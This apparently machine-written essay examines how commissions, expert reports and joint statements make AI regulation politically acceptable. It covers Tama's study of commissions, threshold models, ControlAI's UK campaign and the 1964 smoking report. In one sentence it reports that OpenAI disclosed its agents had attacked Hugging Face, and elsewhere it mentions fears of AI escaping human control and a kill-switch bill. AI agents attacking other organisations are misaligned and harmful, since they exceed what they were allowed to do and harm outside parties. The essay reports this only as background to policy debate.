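A report can do well on two of these and fail on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific exercise for the countries that had signed the UN treaty on biological diversity. It addressed questions that were of little interest to those countries, and they largely ignored it. In the early days of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the organisers put great effort into peer review, but participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of the scientists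 came from their part of the world.

Most legislators cannot judge for themselves whether a technical claim about AI is right. Cash and colleagues observe that people in this position judge credibility "by proxy", from who took part, which organisations were involved, and whether interests seemed to override the science. People also more readily trust advice that others already trust. An inquiry can therefore change which policies legislators find acceptable even if they never read its report, as long as they know who signed it.

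Improving one quality of an inquiry can damage another. When politicians help frame the questions, the answers are more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. An AI inquiry would face the same difficulty with company researchers. They know the most capable systems best, so a panel without them might get the technical facts wrong, but a panel they dominated would look like an industry writing its own rules.

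*Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings, says the test is based on more than 30 case studies. The cases in the working paper include El Niño forecasts, water management and North Atlantic fisheries. Cash and colleagues hold that advice will probably fail if it falls below a threshold on any of the three qualities, but they do not say where the thresholds lie, and they expect them to vary between issues and over time. Almost any ignored report can therefore be explained afterwards by finding a quality it lacked. The test seems sensible as a checklist for designing an inquiry, but it does not single out a legislator's fear of losing votes. Many of the people in these cases, such as farmers deciding when to plant, did not have to win elections.

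### Fifty-one commissions

Tama tested the common belief that commissions achieve nothing. He studied all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006, counting only temporary, purely advisory panels that included at least one private citizen. To measure their influence, he checked whether the government had adopted each panel's main recommendations, wholly or in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commission members, staff and officials, asking them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large).

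The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission came top with 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces came bottom with 1.33. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, the chapter that reports the statistics, Tama tests three predictions about which panels have more influence, and the results supported all of them:

- Panels that respond to a crisis, meaning a disaster or a government scandal, do better than those that someone creates in calm times to promote a goal. A crisis makes the existing policy unpopular, so politicians are looking for a proposal to rally around.
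- Panels that the executive branch creates do better than those that Congress creates. Presidents can appoint members faster, and the members tend to be less divided.
- Panels with a narrow mandate do better than those with a broad one, because they find it easier to agree and to campaign for what they propose.

Tama also considered the rival idea that expertise makes a panel influential, and concluded that political credibility usually matters more. He uses "political credibility" to mean independence, stature and support from both parties, which is closer to what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy than to what they call credibility. This finding is awkward for AI policy because the scientists best able to judge whether a model is dangerous may not be the people whose endorsement makes it politically safe for a senator to act.

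The ratings are fragile. Some commissions' scores come from as few as two interviews, and the median is six. Loch Johnson, a third reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, points out that the National Commission on Terrorism scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, which Johnson thinks had considerable influence behind the scenes, scored only 2.78. Johnson worked for Aspin-Brown, so he is not a neutral judge, but neither were many of the people Tama interviewed. The 9/11 Commission is also an odd case to have at the top, because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Tama replies that the conditions under which a panel is created do not determine its impact, and that much depends on how its members do the job. The 9/11 commissioners used private money to lobby for their proposals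 long after the commission had closed.

Other researchers disagree about how often commissions succeed. Tama cites a 1975 study of 99 US commissions in which Thomas Wolanin found that the president or Congress had acted on an important recommendation in roughly half the cases. Amy Zegart reviewed twelve commissions and task forces on intelligence and terrorism between 1991 and the September 2001 attacks, and found that the government did little of what they recommended. Zegart found less success partly because she counted a reform only if the government carried it out, while Tama required only that the government adopt it. She also studied a decade without a major crisis, when Tama would expect commissions to fail.

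Neither of Tama's measures records acceptability. The Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel that reported in 2006, would score badly on adoption because neither Bush nor Congress took up most of its main proposals. But officials from Barack Obama's presidential campaign told Tama that Obama had deliberately based his plan for ending the war on its report. Obama needed to prove himself on national security, and he could now oppose Bush's policy with a document that prominent Republicans had signed. Hastedt thinks Tama overreaches in counting this as influence on policy, but it is quite good evidence that a report can make a position safer to hold without changing any law.

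### Cause and cover

Even a perfect count of adopted recommendations would leave the effect of commissions uncertain, because governments don't appoint them at random. After a disaster, politicians want both reform and an inquiry, so the reform might have followed without the inquiry.

Sponsors' reasons for appointing an inquiry can bias such a count in either direction. Some want to advance reforms they already favour, as Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, did when he sponsored a commission on the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut. If most inquiries are like that, adoption rates will overstate their influence. Other sponsors want to postpone a decision or escape blame, and Tama accepts that this may happen often. Obama, as a candidate in 2008, called the appointment of a commission "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Adoption rates will understate what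 a sincere sponsor could achieve if most inquiries are of this kind.

The Robb-Silberman Commission is the best evidence that a commission created for cynical reasons can still change policy. Bush created it mainly to relieve election-year pressure, but it proposed reorganising the FBI's intelligence work and creating a national security division in the Justice Department, and he did both within a year of receiving the report. According to a senior official, the White House had not considered changes on that scale before. The FBI's director opposed the plan for his agency. A Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission", and a senior FBI official agreed. Both were recalling events from a few years earlier, but the FBI official had no obvious reason to flatter the commission, since the FBI had lost the argument.

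An inquiry can make a policy more acceptable even if its sponsor already wanted the policy. Suppose a minister wants to license AI developers but fears that voters would punish her for it. If an inquiry's endorsement lets her announce the policy safely, the inquiry has changed what is acceptable without changing her mind. But if she could have announced it just as safely on her own, the inquiry has only delayed the announcement. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know which policies politicians could have safely supported without the report.

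A researcher could count the public backers of each policy before and after a single inquiry's report, and compare the policies that the panel endorsed with those it considered and left out. This would work better than comparing similar crises with and without an inquiry, because there are few of them and they differ in too many ways. She would also need to note beforehand which policies the government had already promised. Both groups of policies come from the same crisis and the same government, so a rise in support for the endorsed policies alone would be fairly good evidence that the endorsement mattered. The panel might still have picked policies that were gaining support anyway, so she would also need to check when the rise began. If it began when the government appointed the panel, or earlier, the report cannot have started it.

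### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Researchers cannot easily assign inquiries at random, but they can randomly choose which politicians hear about research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues did this at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in Brazil (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Of the 1,818 mayors in their sample, they invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders.

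Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent attended. In the control group, 31.7 per cent of respondents reported using reminders, and attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3; 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21). Averaged over everyone invited, whether or not they attended, the effect was roughly four points. The session had no effect on two other policies that the interviewers asked about, which counts against the idea that it merely made mayors keener on reform or on collecting taxes.

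In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, Hjort and colleagues tested whether research changes beliefs. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. They then moved their own estimates towards the result, giving more weight to larger studies, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

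Together the experiments make it hard to argue that politicians ignore evidence, but they give much weaker support to the claim that evidence makes a policy acceptable. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial, and Brazilian mayors can adopt them without winning over a legislature. The mayors were already free to act and lacked only information. Those who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, which is consistent with electoral risk mattering little, although the sample was too small to exclude a difference. Hjort and colleagues also cannot rule out that a bare recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked equally well.

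A closer test for AI would be to brief randomly chosen legislators on a controversial policy, such as licensing. Some would hear only the evidence, and others would also hear that a bipartisan panel had unanimously endorsed the policy. If only the second group became more willing to back licensing in public, the endorsement would explain the change.

### Baird's case for an AI commission

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (23 October 2026), Zoë Baird, a former technology adviser to the US commerce secretary, calls on Congress to set up a bipartisan commission on AI with members from inside and outside government. She wants a first report within six months so that the new Congress can begin work on regulation in the spring. In the meantime, she wants the government to require safety reviews and place independent reviewers inside AI companies.

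The commission would answer four questions. What should the federal government do about AI, and what capabilities does it need? What should developers and users of AI systems be responsible for, and how should the government enforce it? How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks? Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China? Members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and of business, including AI developers.

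Baird argues that the debate over whether to act should end when the people who build a technology warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation. On this view, Congress mainly lacks a proposal. But she also says Congress and the president are far from consensus on the government's role, so the commission would have to make regulation politically safer to support as well as work out its details. The table compares her plan with the 9/11 Commission, one of her precedents, and with the conditions that Tama associates with influence.

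| Condition | 9/11 Commission | Baird's AI commission |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster or government scandal | Yes | Warnings and incidents, but no comparable disaster |
| Created by the executive branch | No | No |
| Narrow mandate | No | No |
| Members who do not hold office | All | Some |

The proposal looks weak in this comparison, mostly because of the first row. The 9/11 Commission overcame two of the same disadvantages, but it followed an attack on American soil. The AI incidents of 2026 embarrassed companies more than they did the government, and Tama would probably class Baird's commission with the panels that usually fail, though a worse incident could quickly change that.

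Her other precedent is the Aspin-Brown Commission, from the end of the Cold War. When some in Congress questioned whether the CIA still had a purpose, the commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. But its score of 2.78 is below the median, and Zegart's findings suggest that the advice of that decade changed little before 2001. Harold Brown, one of the commission's chairmen, told Tama that its members had not made "a big push" for their proposals. Baird does not mention a precedent closer to AI in subject, a commission on cybersecurity. Congress wrote 25 of that commission's recommendations into the annual defence bill, which it passed over a presidential veto at the start of 2021.

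The timetable is ambitious too. The 9/11 Commission took about a year and a half. Baird says that a private task force on national security and information, which the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, produced a detailed plan in six months, and that the 9/11 Commission later incorporated its ideas. She ran the foundation, so she may overstate the task force's influence. The task force did not have to wait for party leaders to choose its members. If speed matters most, a foundation could convene a similar group on AI now and give its draft to an official commission later.

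Giving commission seats to sitting committee leaders is risky because they face the partisan pressures that Tama wants to keep out. But they could also be the commission's most useful members. Tama agrees with Hastedt that a commission's ideas need a champion inside government, and a committee chair who had helped write the report could take its bill through her own committee.

The strongest argument for setting up an inquiry without waiting for a disaster comes from the Hart-Rudman Commission. Eight months before the September 2001 attacks, it warned of catastrophic terrorism in the United States and proposed an agency for homeland security. The New York Times published no articles about the warnings at the time, and Bush and his vice-president declined a briefing, so a Congress judging the commission in the first six months would have considered it a failure. After the attacks, Senator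 Joseph Lieberman took up the proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security followed. Tama thinks the department might not exist if the commission had not suggested it first.

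## How politicians come to state a position in public

An inquiry's endorsement can make a position safer to hold, but each legislator still has to decide when to state it publicly. Many look first at what their colleagues are doing. If most legislators are waiting for someone else to speak, a view that many hold privately will look rare, and the Overton window will seem narrower than it is.

### Views that people keep to themselves

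Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people publicly state a preference that differs from their private one because of how others would react. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) cites research in which American college graduates expressed less support for immigration restrictions when interviewers asked them directly than when researchers measured their views less obtrusively.

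Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a view but act as if they accept it because they wrongly believe that most of the others do. In 1968, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. Kuran argued that a similar misperception sustained the Soviet regime in the late 1980s. Many citizens opposed the regime but thought that others supported it, and an honest referendum would have quickly corrected that belief.

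A legislator may stay silent because she underestimates how many of her colleagues agree with her, or because she has judged them correctly and knows that her party would punish her for speaking. A list of those who agree might be enough to make her speak in the first case, but it won't help much in the second.

The evidence of such silence about AI is mostly anecdotal. In March 2023 *The Overton Window widens*, a post on a forum about AI risk, was written for people who were nervous about saying that AI might overpower humanity. It collected news articles and remarks by famous people to show that the idea was less strange than they feared. One commenter listed American politicians who had reacted to recent advances but did not know of any who had discussed existential risk. Two years later the blog Bayesian Investor described influential people in Washington as still reluctant to talk about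 an AI takeover. But it quoted someone who had sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts such a takeover. This person approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They were not a random sample, but it seems that some people in Washington were willing to speak publicly and had not been asked.

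Advocates keep quiet too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely about existential risk in private obscure the subject in public. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the submission before reading the rest. An official who read only that submission could reasonably conclude that none of the organisations was worried about extinction. CeSIA declined to sign, but it had removed the page about risks from its own website, which its head now regrets.

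The same author guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If so, many of those who stay quiet have no opinion yet and would need persuading before they had a position to state. As an advocate, the author has an interest in saying this, but the guess is a reason not to assume that every quiet policymaker is privately alarmed.

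### Granovetter's hundred people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out how many people will act when each is watching the others. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no decision whose advantages or drawbacks depend on how many others make it, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number of others, or the share of the group, who must act before the advantages of acting outweigh the drawbacks for her. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else does.

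In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts the riot by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

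If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

To calculate the result for any group, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins in the next round, so

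r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold the crowd has reached has then joined. Large jumps can also occur without the artificial row of thresholds from 0 to 99. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people out of 100. If the standard deviation, which measures how much the thresholds vary, is 12, the equation gives a riot of about four people, but if it is 13, nearly everybody joins.

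Granovetter imagines how newspapers would report the first two crowds. One story describes a mob of radicals rioting, and the other describes a lone troublemaker breaking a window while solid citizens look on. Because the crowds are almost identical, he warns against inferring what people want from what the group did. Similarly, two legislatures with nearly the same private opinions can receive similar warnings about AI, and one can respond with dozens of speeches while the other responds with only one. The single speech is weak evidence that legislators disagreed with the warning, and the dozens of speeches do not show that many legislators changed their minds.

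The threshold model takes thresholds as given, and nobody knows a legislator's threshold beforehand, so, like the availability cascade, it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Legislators also do not count all colleagues equally. A Republican senator may ignore twenty Democrats but be strongly influenced by one Republican committee chair, in which case each party needs its own chain. An event can also lower everyone's threshold at once. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. They may have been following one another or reading about the same incidents. The essay's claim that the number doubled about every five and a half months cannot hold for the whole period, since a handful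 would then have become several hundred.

### Two true facts about Pittsburgh

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether people become more willing to express a stigmatised view when they learn that it is probably popular. For their main experiment, in 2018, they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area and told each half a different true fact about the 2016 presidential election. One half learned that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains Pittsburgh, and the other half learned that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area.

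They then offered each participant an extra dollar for authorising a donation to a group that wants to reduce immigration. To make the group's position clear, they quoted its founder, who argued that European-American culture needs a clear European-American majority. They promised half the participants anonymity and let the other half believe their names might appear beside their decisions on a website for participants from the area. The table gives the percentage who authorised the donation.

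| What participants read | Anonymous decision | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30 | 20 |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31 | 33 |

The news about Trump did not change how people donated in private, so it probably did not make them more hostile to immigration. It removed their reluctance to donate in public. Participants who read about his victory also estimated that more Pittsburgh voters agreed with the founder's statement, with an average estimate of 50.1 per cent compared with 42.6 per cent among the others. This supports the explanation, but the researchers asked for the estimates after the donation, and some donors may have raised theirs to justify donating.

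The main experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether Trump's victory made the donation respectable or Clinton's victory made it shameful. An earlier experiment around the 2016 election suggests that Trump's victory made it respectable. Before the election, people who had heard nothing about Trump's rising popularity were less likely to donate if they expected somebody to see it, and his victory eliminated that difference.

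In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 1,830 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave more to people who had donated publicly in an area that they believed Trump had won. The researchers think the Democrats allowed for the possibility that these donors were only fitting in with the people around them.

If legislators behave in a similar way, an election result, a poll or a list of signatories can lead some of them to state a position they already held in private. But a legislator has more to lose than a survey participant with a dollar at stake, and much of the risk comes from donors and party managers, whose views she may already know well. The Democrats' leniency also affects how signatures should be interpreted. Once a position looks popular, some people will sign to fit in, so a late signature is weaker evidence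 of conviction than an early one.

### Radical allies

In the popular version of the Overton window, an outrageous demand makes a bold one look moderate. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with a total of 2,772 people, that come close to testing this. A radical flank is a group whose demands or behavior are more extreme than those of others in the same movement, and the researchers varied demands and behavior separately.

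In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The group either held peaceful marches or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

When one group used radical tactics, average support for a more moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points, about a seventh of a standard deviation, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Willingness to act on the moderates' behalf rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Support also rose slightly in the other experiment, on animal rights. Radical demands did not change support for the moderate group in either experiment. This counts against the popular version of the Overton window, which is about demands rather than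 tactics.

The group that used radical tactics lost support. Its moderate ally gained support, but that gain did not clearly extend to policy. The tactics did not change people's answers to wider questions about animals, such as whether they would eat less meat, and Simpson and colleagues report only that the tactics did not reduce support for climate policies.

Radical allies can also do harm. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. After a longer gap, they might have remembered only that people in the movement throw stones. Simpson and colleagues also expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same, and to grow if the moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals. *Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes six experiments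 in which extreme protest made people identify less with the movement that used it.

A radical flank does not always increase support for a movement's moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants fake newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable catering at a university (485 people) and an American campaign against fracking (455 people). The radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British case, but its only effect in the American case was to reduce support for the radicals.

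Most people who want to ban superintelligence make a radical demand but use conventional tactics, such as open letters and draft bills. This evidence suggests that their demand alone would not make licensing AI developers look more moderate to the public. Legislators choosing between two bills may react differently, but none of these experiments tested them. If somebody attacked a data centre in the name of AI safety, groups that favour licensing would have good reason to condemn the attack quickly.

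### Four collective statements

Since 2023, researchers, public figures and company employees have issued four prominent joint statements on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the first and third, and the Center for AI Safety organised the second.

| Statement | Request | Signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; governments should impose a moratorium if companies refuse | AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk |
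| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Bengio; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; US Representative Ted Lieu |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser |
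| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government support for tools to pace AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies |

No government imposed the pause that the letter called for. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded to the letter by asking for a summit of world leaders, which was much easier to request. The letter still gave politicians a reason to talk about controlling AI, even if they rejected a pause.

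The extinction statement contains a single sentence and proposes no law. That made it easy to sign, including for company heads who signed neither the call for a pause nor the later call for a prohibition. Politicians could also repeat it without committing themselves to a policy, and its wording soon entered official texts. Few politicians put their own names to such a warning, though. At the end of 2024, Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

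The October 2025 statement asked for a policy, and its signatories came from opposing political camps. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Tama found that political credibility matters more than expertise, which suggests why such names could help. A Republican who fears sounding like a left-wing campaigner can point to Bannon's signature, and a Democrat can point to Rice's.

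At least one politician used the statement in this way. In February 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened an article with it and called for an international moratorium (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). But he also cited the head of MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so he might have taken the same position without the statement.

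In September, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed another in the United States. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The bills came eleven months after the statement, and several serious incidents occurred in between, so it is hard to tell how much the statement contributed.

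"Pacing the Frontier" drew much less response than Coxon's resignation did, according to Lichtenberg. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, mentions a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act that members of Congress introduced the same month. But OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is a more obvious reason for a bill about shutting systems down than a letter about pacing. In September, after Coxon's post, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for pacing. The employees' letter may have made that easier by showing how many people in the industry agreed, or the chief executives may have been answering Coxon.

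### ControlAI's signatures in the UK

Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In December 2024 its staff, who had no existing contacts among UK parliamentarians, began asking them individually to sign a statement. lgonza and a co-writer wrote the fullest account of the campaign. They belong to an organisation that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. ControlAI supplied some of their data and had the chance to comment on a draft.

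By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. On 30 July Ahmed put the total at more than 125.

Roughly three full-time staff did most of this through more than 160 meetings. About half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters went on to sign, though politicians who agree to meet are probably more open to the subject than those who refuse. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced only five to ten signatures. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* displays supporters' names and invites other members to have their "name and face appear here". In Granovetter's terms, this lets a hesitant MP see whether enough others have signed to reach her threshold.

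The signatures look more like the steady result of meetings than like a chain reaction of the kind in Granovetter's first crowd, which would have made them arrive faster over time. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives more than 110 signatures from December 2024 to January 2026, an average of around eight a month. About 15 more came in the next three months or so, and the published total then barely changed through the end of July. These figures are rounded, and ControlAI may not have updated them promptly.

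In the first sentence of the statement, signatories report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for extinction risk to be a global priority. They can agree that this call was made without fearing extinction themselves, so the number of signatories does not measure how many hold that fear. They themselves claim that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking her own government to keep it.

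The count therefore measures how many parliamentarians will publicly put their names to a warning about superintelligence and a call for binding regulation. It does not measure support for ControlAI's own goal, which its *Superintelligent AI* states as a prohibition, or show how anyone would vote on a bill. Nearly half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who never face an election. Only about 7 per cent of the 650 MPs had signed by May. lgonza's figure of 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians appears too high, because it seems to include signatories from the devolved legislatures but divide by Westminster's membership alone.

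The campaign looks fast compared with earlier ones. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians on an issue that Parliament already took seriously. But how quickly a campaign recruits politicians is a poor guide to whether its policy will be adopted. Starting in 2005, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to sign, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. That campaign also had around 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

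ControlAI has had little access to the people who write government bills. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers could keep signing for a long time without the government changing its position.

Some acts, such as tabling an amendment, commit a politician to more than the statement does. In March 2026 Sobel tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI says that more than ten MPs supported it, and lgonza names Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru among their parties. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

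Sobel's September bill, which ControlAI drafted, goes further. It would ban superintelligence and restrict the resources for building it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says the bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that could seriously damage national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities. Private members' bills like this one seldom become law without government help, and Mondaq thought it unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

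*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that, within a week of the bill's introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the ban on superintelligence. That is about three-quarters of the number who had signed the much milder statement at Westminster by May, and many may be the same people. The letter is still better evidence than the ControlAI count that some parliamentarians could now support a ban in public, because it concerns a specific bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

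Burnham has described the danger in similar terms. He told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that AI systems building better ones without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the AI Security Institute's view that capabilities could outpace human control. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. Since he had official advice and a recent attack to cite, the signatures may not have influenced his warning. He proposed that countries agree on guardrails at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, which commits him to far less at home than Sobel's ban would.

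## What reports changed in other policy areas

It is too early to know how the campaign to ban superintelligence will end, but in other policy areas enough time has passed to compare what experts recommended with what governments did. This section covers five cases, which are cigarettes in the United States, free trade in Canada, sex and obscenity laws in Britain, Britain's net-zero emissions target, and mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

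### Disasters and long periods of calm

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect what American policymakers pay attention to. His *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, harmful, fairly rare and mainly affects one place or group. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time, so the officials and companies that normally control an issue cannot prepare their response first. A report is not a focusing event in this sense because it harms nobody, but a government can publish one in a way that surprises everybody at once.

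In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies hardly change for decades while a few change drastically within a few years. In their account, a small group of officials, legislators and businesses can run a policy undisturbed as long as the public thinks well of it. If the public's impression worsens, other committees, agencies and courts take an interest, and each newcomer makes it easier for the next to join. Their best-known example is American nuclear power, whose promoters lost control of the issue as people came to associate it with danger. An expert report could start this kind of change, even without a disaster, by altering how people see the subject.

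### Cigarettes

In June 1954, a decade before the surgeon general's 1964 report on smoking, 90 per cent of American adults told Gallup that they had recently heard or read that cigarettes might cause lung cancer, but only 39 per cent believed it. In June 1957 Leroy Burney, then surgeon general, announced the US Public Health Service's official position that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause. About half of Americans agreed that summer, and 44 per cent did a year later. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects these polls.

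The next attempt began in June 1961, when four private health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* recounts that his administration acted only the following year, after the Royal College of Physicians in London had published a study critical of smoking. Luther Terry, the surgeon general, let the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, and the health organisations nominate members of an expert panel, and he accepted only people who had taken no previous stand on tobacco. Of the ten he appointed, five smoked, according to PBS. Including the industry in the selection was a good way to secure what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy, because the industry could hardly call the panel biased after helping to choose it.

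The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles in just over a year. It concluded that the death rate was 70 per cent higher among smokers than non-smokers, and that the average smoker had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. Terry announced the findings on a Saturday, 11 January 1964, to limit the effect on the stock market and get into the Sunday papers. Twenty years later he remembered that the report "hit the country like a bombshell" and led the news on every American radio and television station.

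| Gallup poll | Believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer (%) |
|---|---|
| June 1954 | 39 |
| June–July 1957 | 50 |
| July 1958 | 44 |
| June 1959 | 55 |
| June 1962 | 47 |
| July 1963 | 53 |
| March 1964 | 62 |
| July 1969 | 67 |
| August 1977 | 81 |

The National Library of Medicine credits the report with a much larger shift, from 44 per cent in 1958 to 78 per cent in 1968. But 1958 was the lowest reading after 1954, so starting there makes the rise look bigger. Duch and colleagues list no reading of 78 per cent for 1968, and Gallup found only 67 per cent in 1969. Belief rose by nine points between July 1963 and March 1964, which is a fairer comparison. Sampling error alone can't explain that rise, but belief had also jumped by eleven points between 1958 and 1959 and then fallen back. The better reason to think the report had a lasting effect is that belief did not drop back after 1964.

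Gallup asked about a medical fact rather than a policy. The committee called smoking a hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action" but left the choice of action to politicians. Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio around the end of the decade. Smithsonian Magazine describes the first warning as weakly worded. Smoking rates hardly changed at first. In Gallup's polls from 1944 to 1972, the share of Americans who said they smoked stayed between 40 and 45 per cent.

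The evidence against smoking had been accumulating since the 1930s, so belief in the link would probably have kept rising without Terry's committee. But in 1954 the six largest cigarette manufacturers had created a research committee that, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, paid scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. The strongest sign that the 1964 report mattered is that Congress had not acted seven years earlier, when Burney, who then held Terry's office, drew much the same conclusion about lung cancer. Terry had more evidence, but he also had a panel that the industry had helped to select.

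### Free trade in Canada

In 1911 Canadian voters voted out a government that had agreed to freer trade with the United States, and for most of the century politicians took this as a warning. Brian Mulroney opposed free trade when he ran for the leadership of the Progressive Conservatives in 1983. His former policy adviser McMillan (2007), in *How Free Trade Came to Canada*, says that Mulroney objected less to the economics of free trade than to its "political perils". In December 1984, as prime minister, Mulroney told an audience in New York that Canada was open for business, but somebody had cut a concrete statement on free trade from his text.

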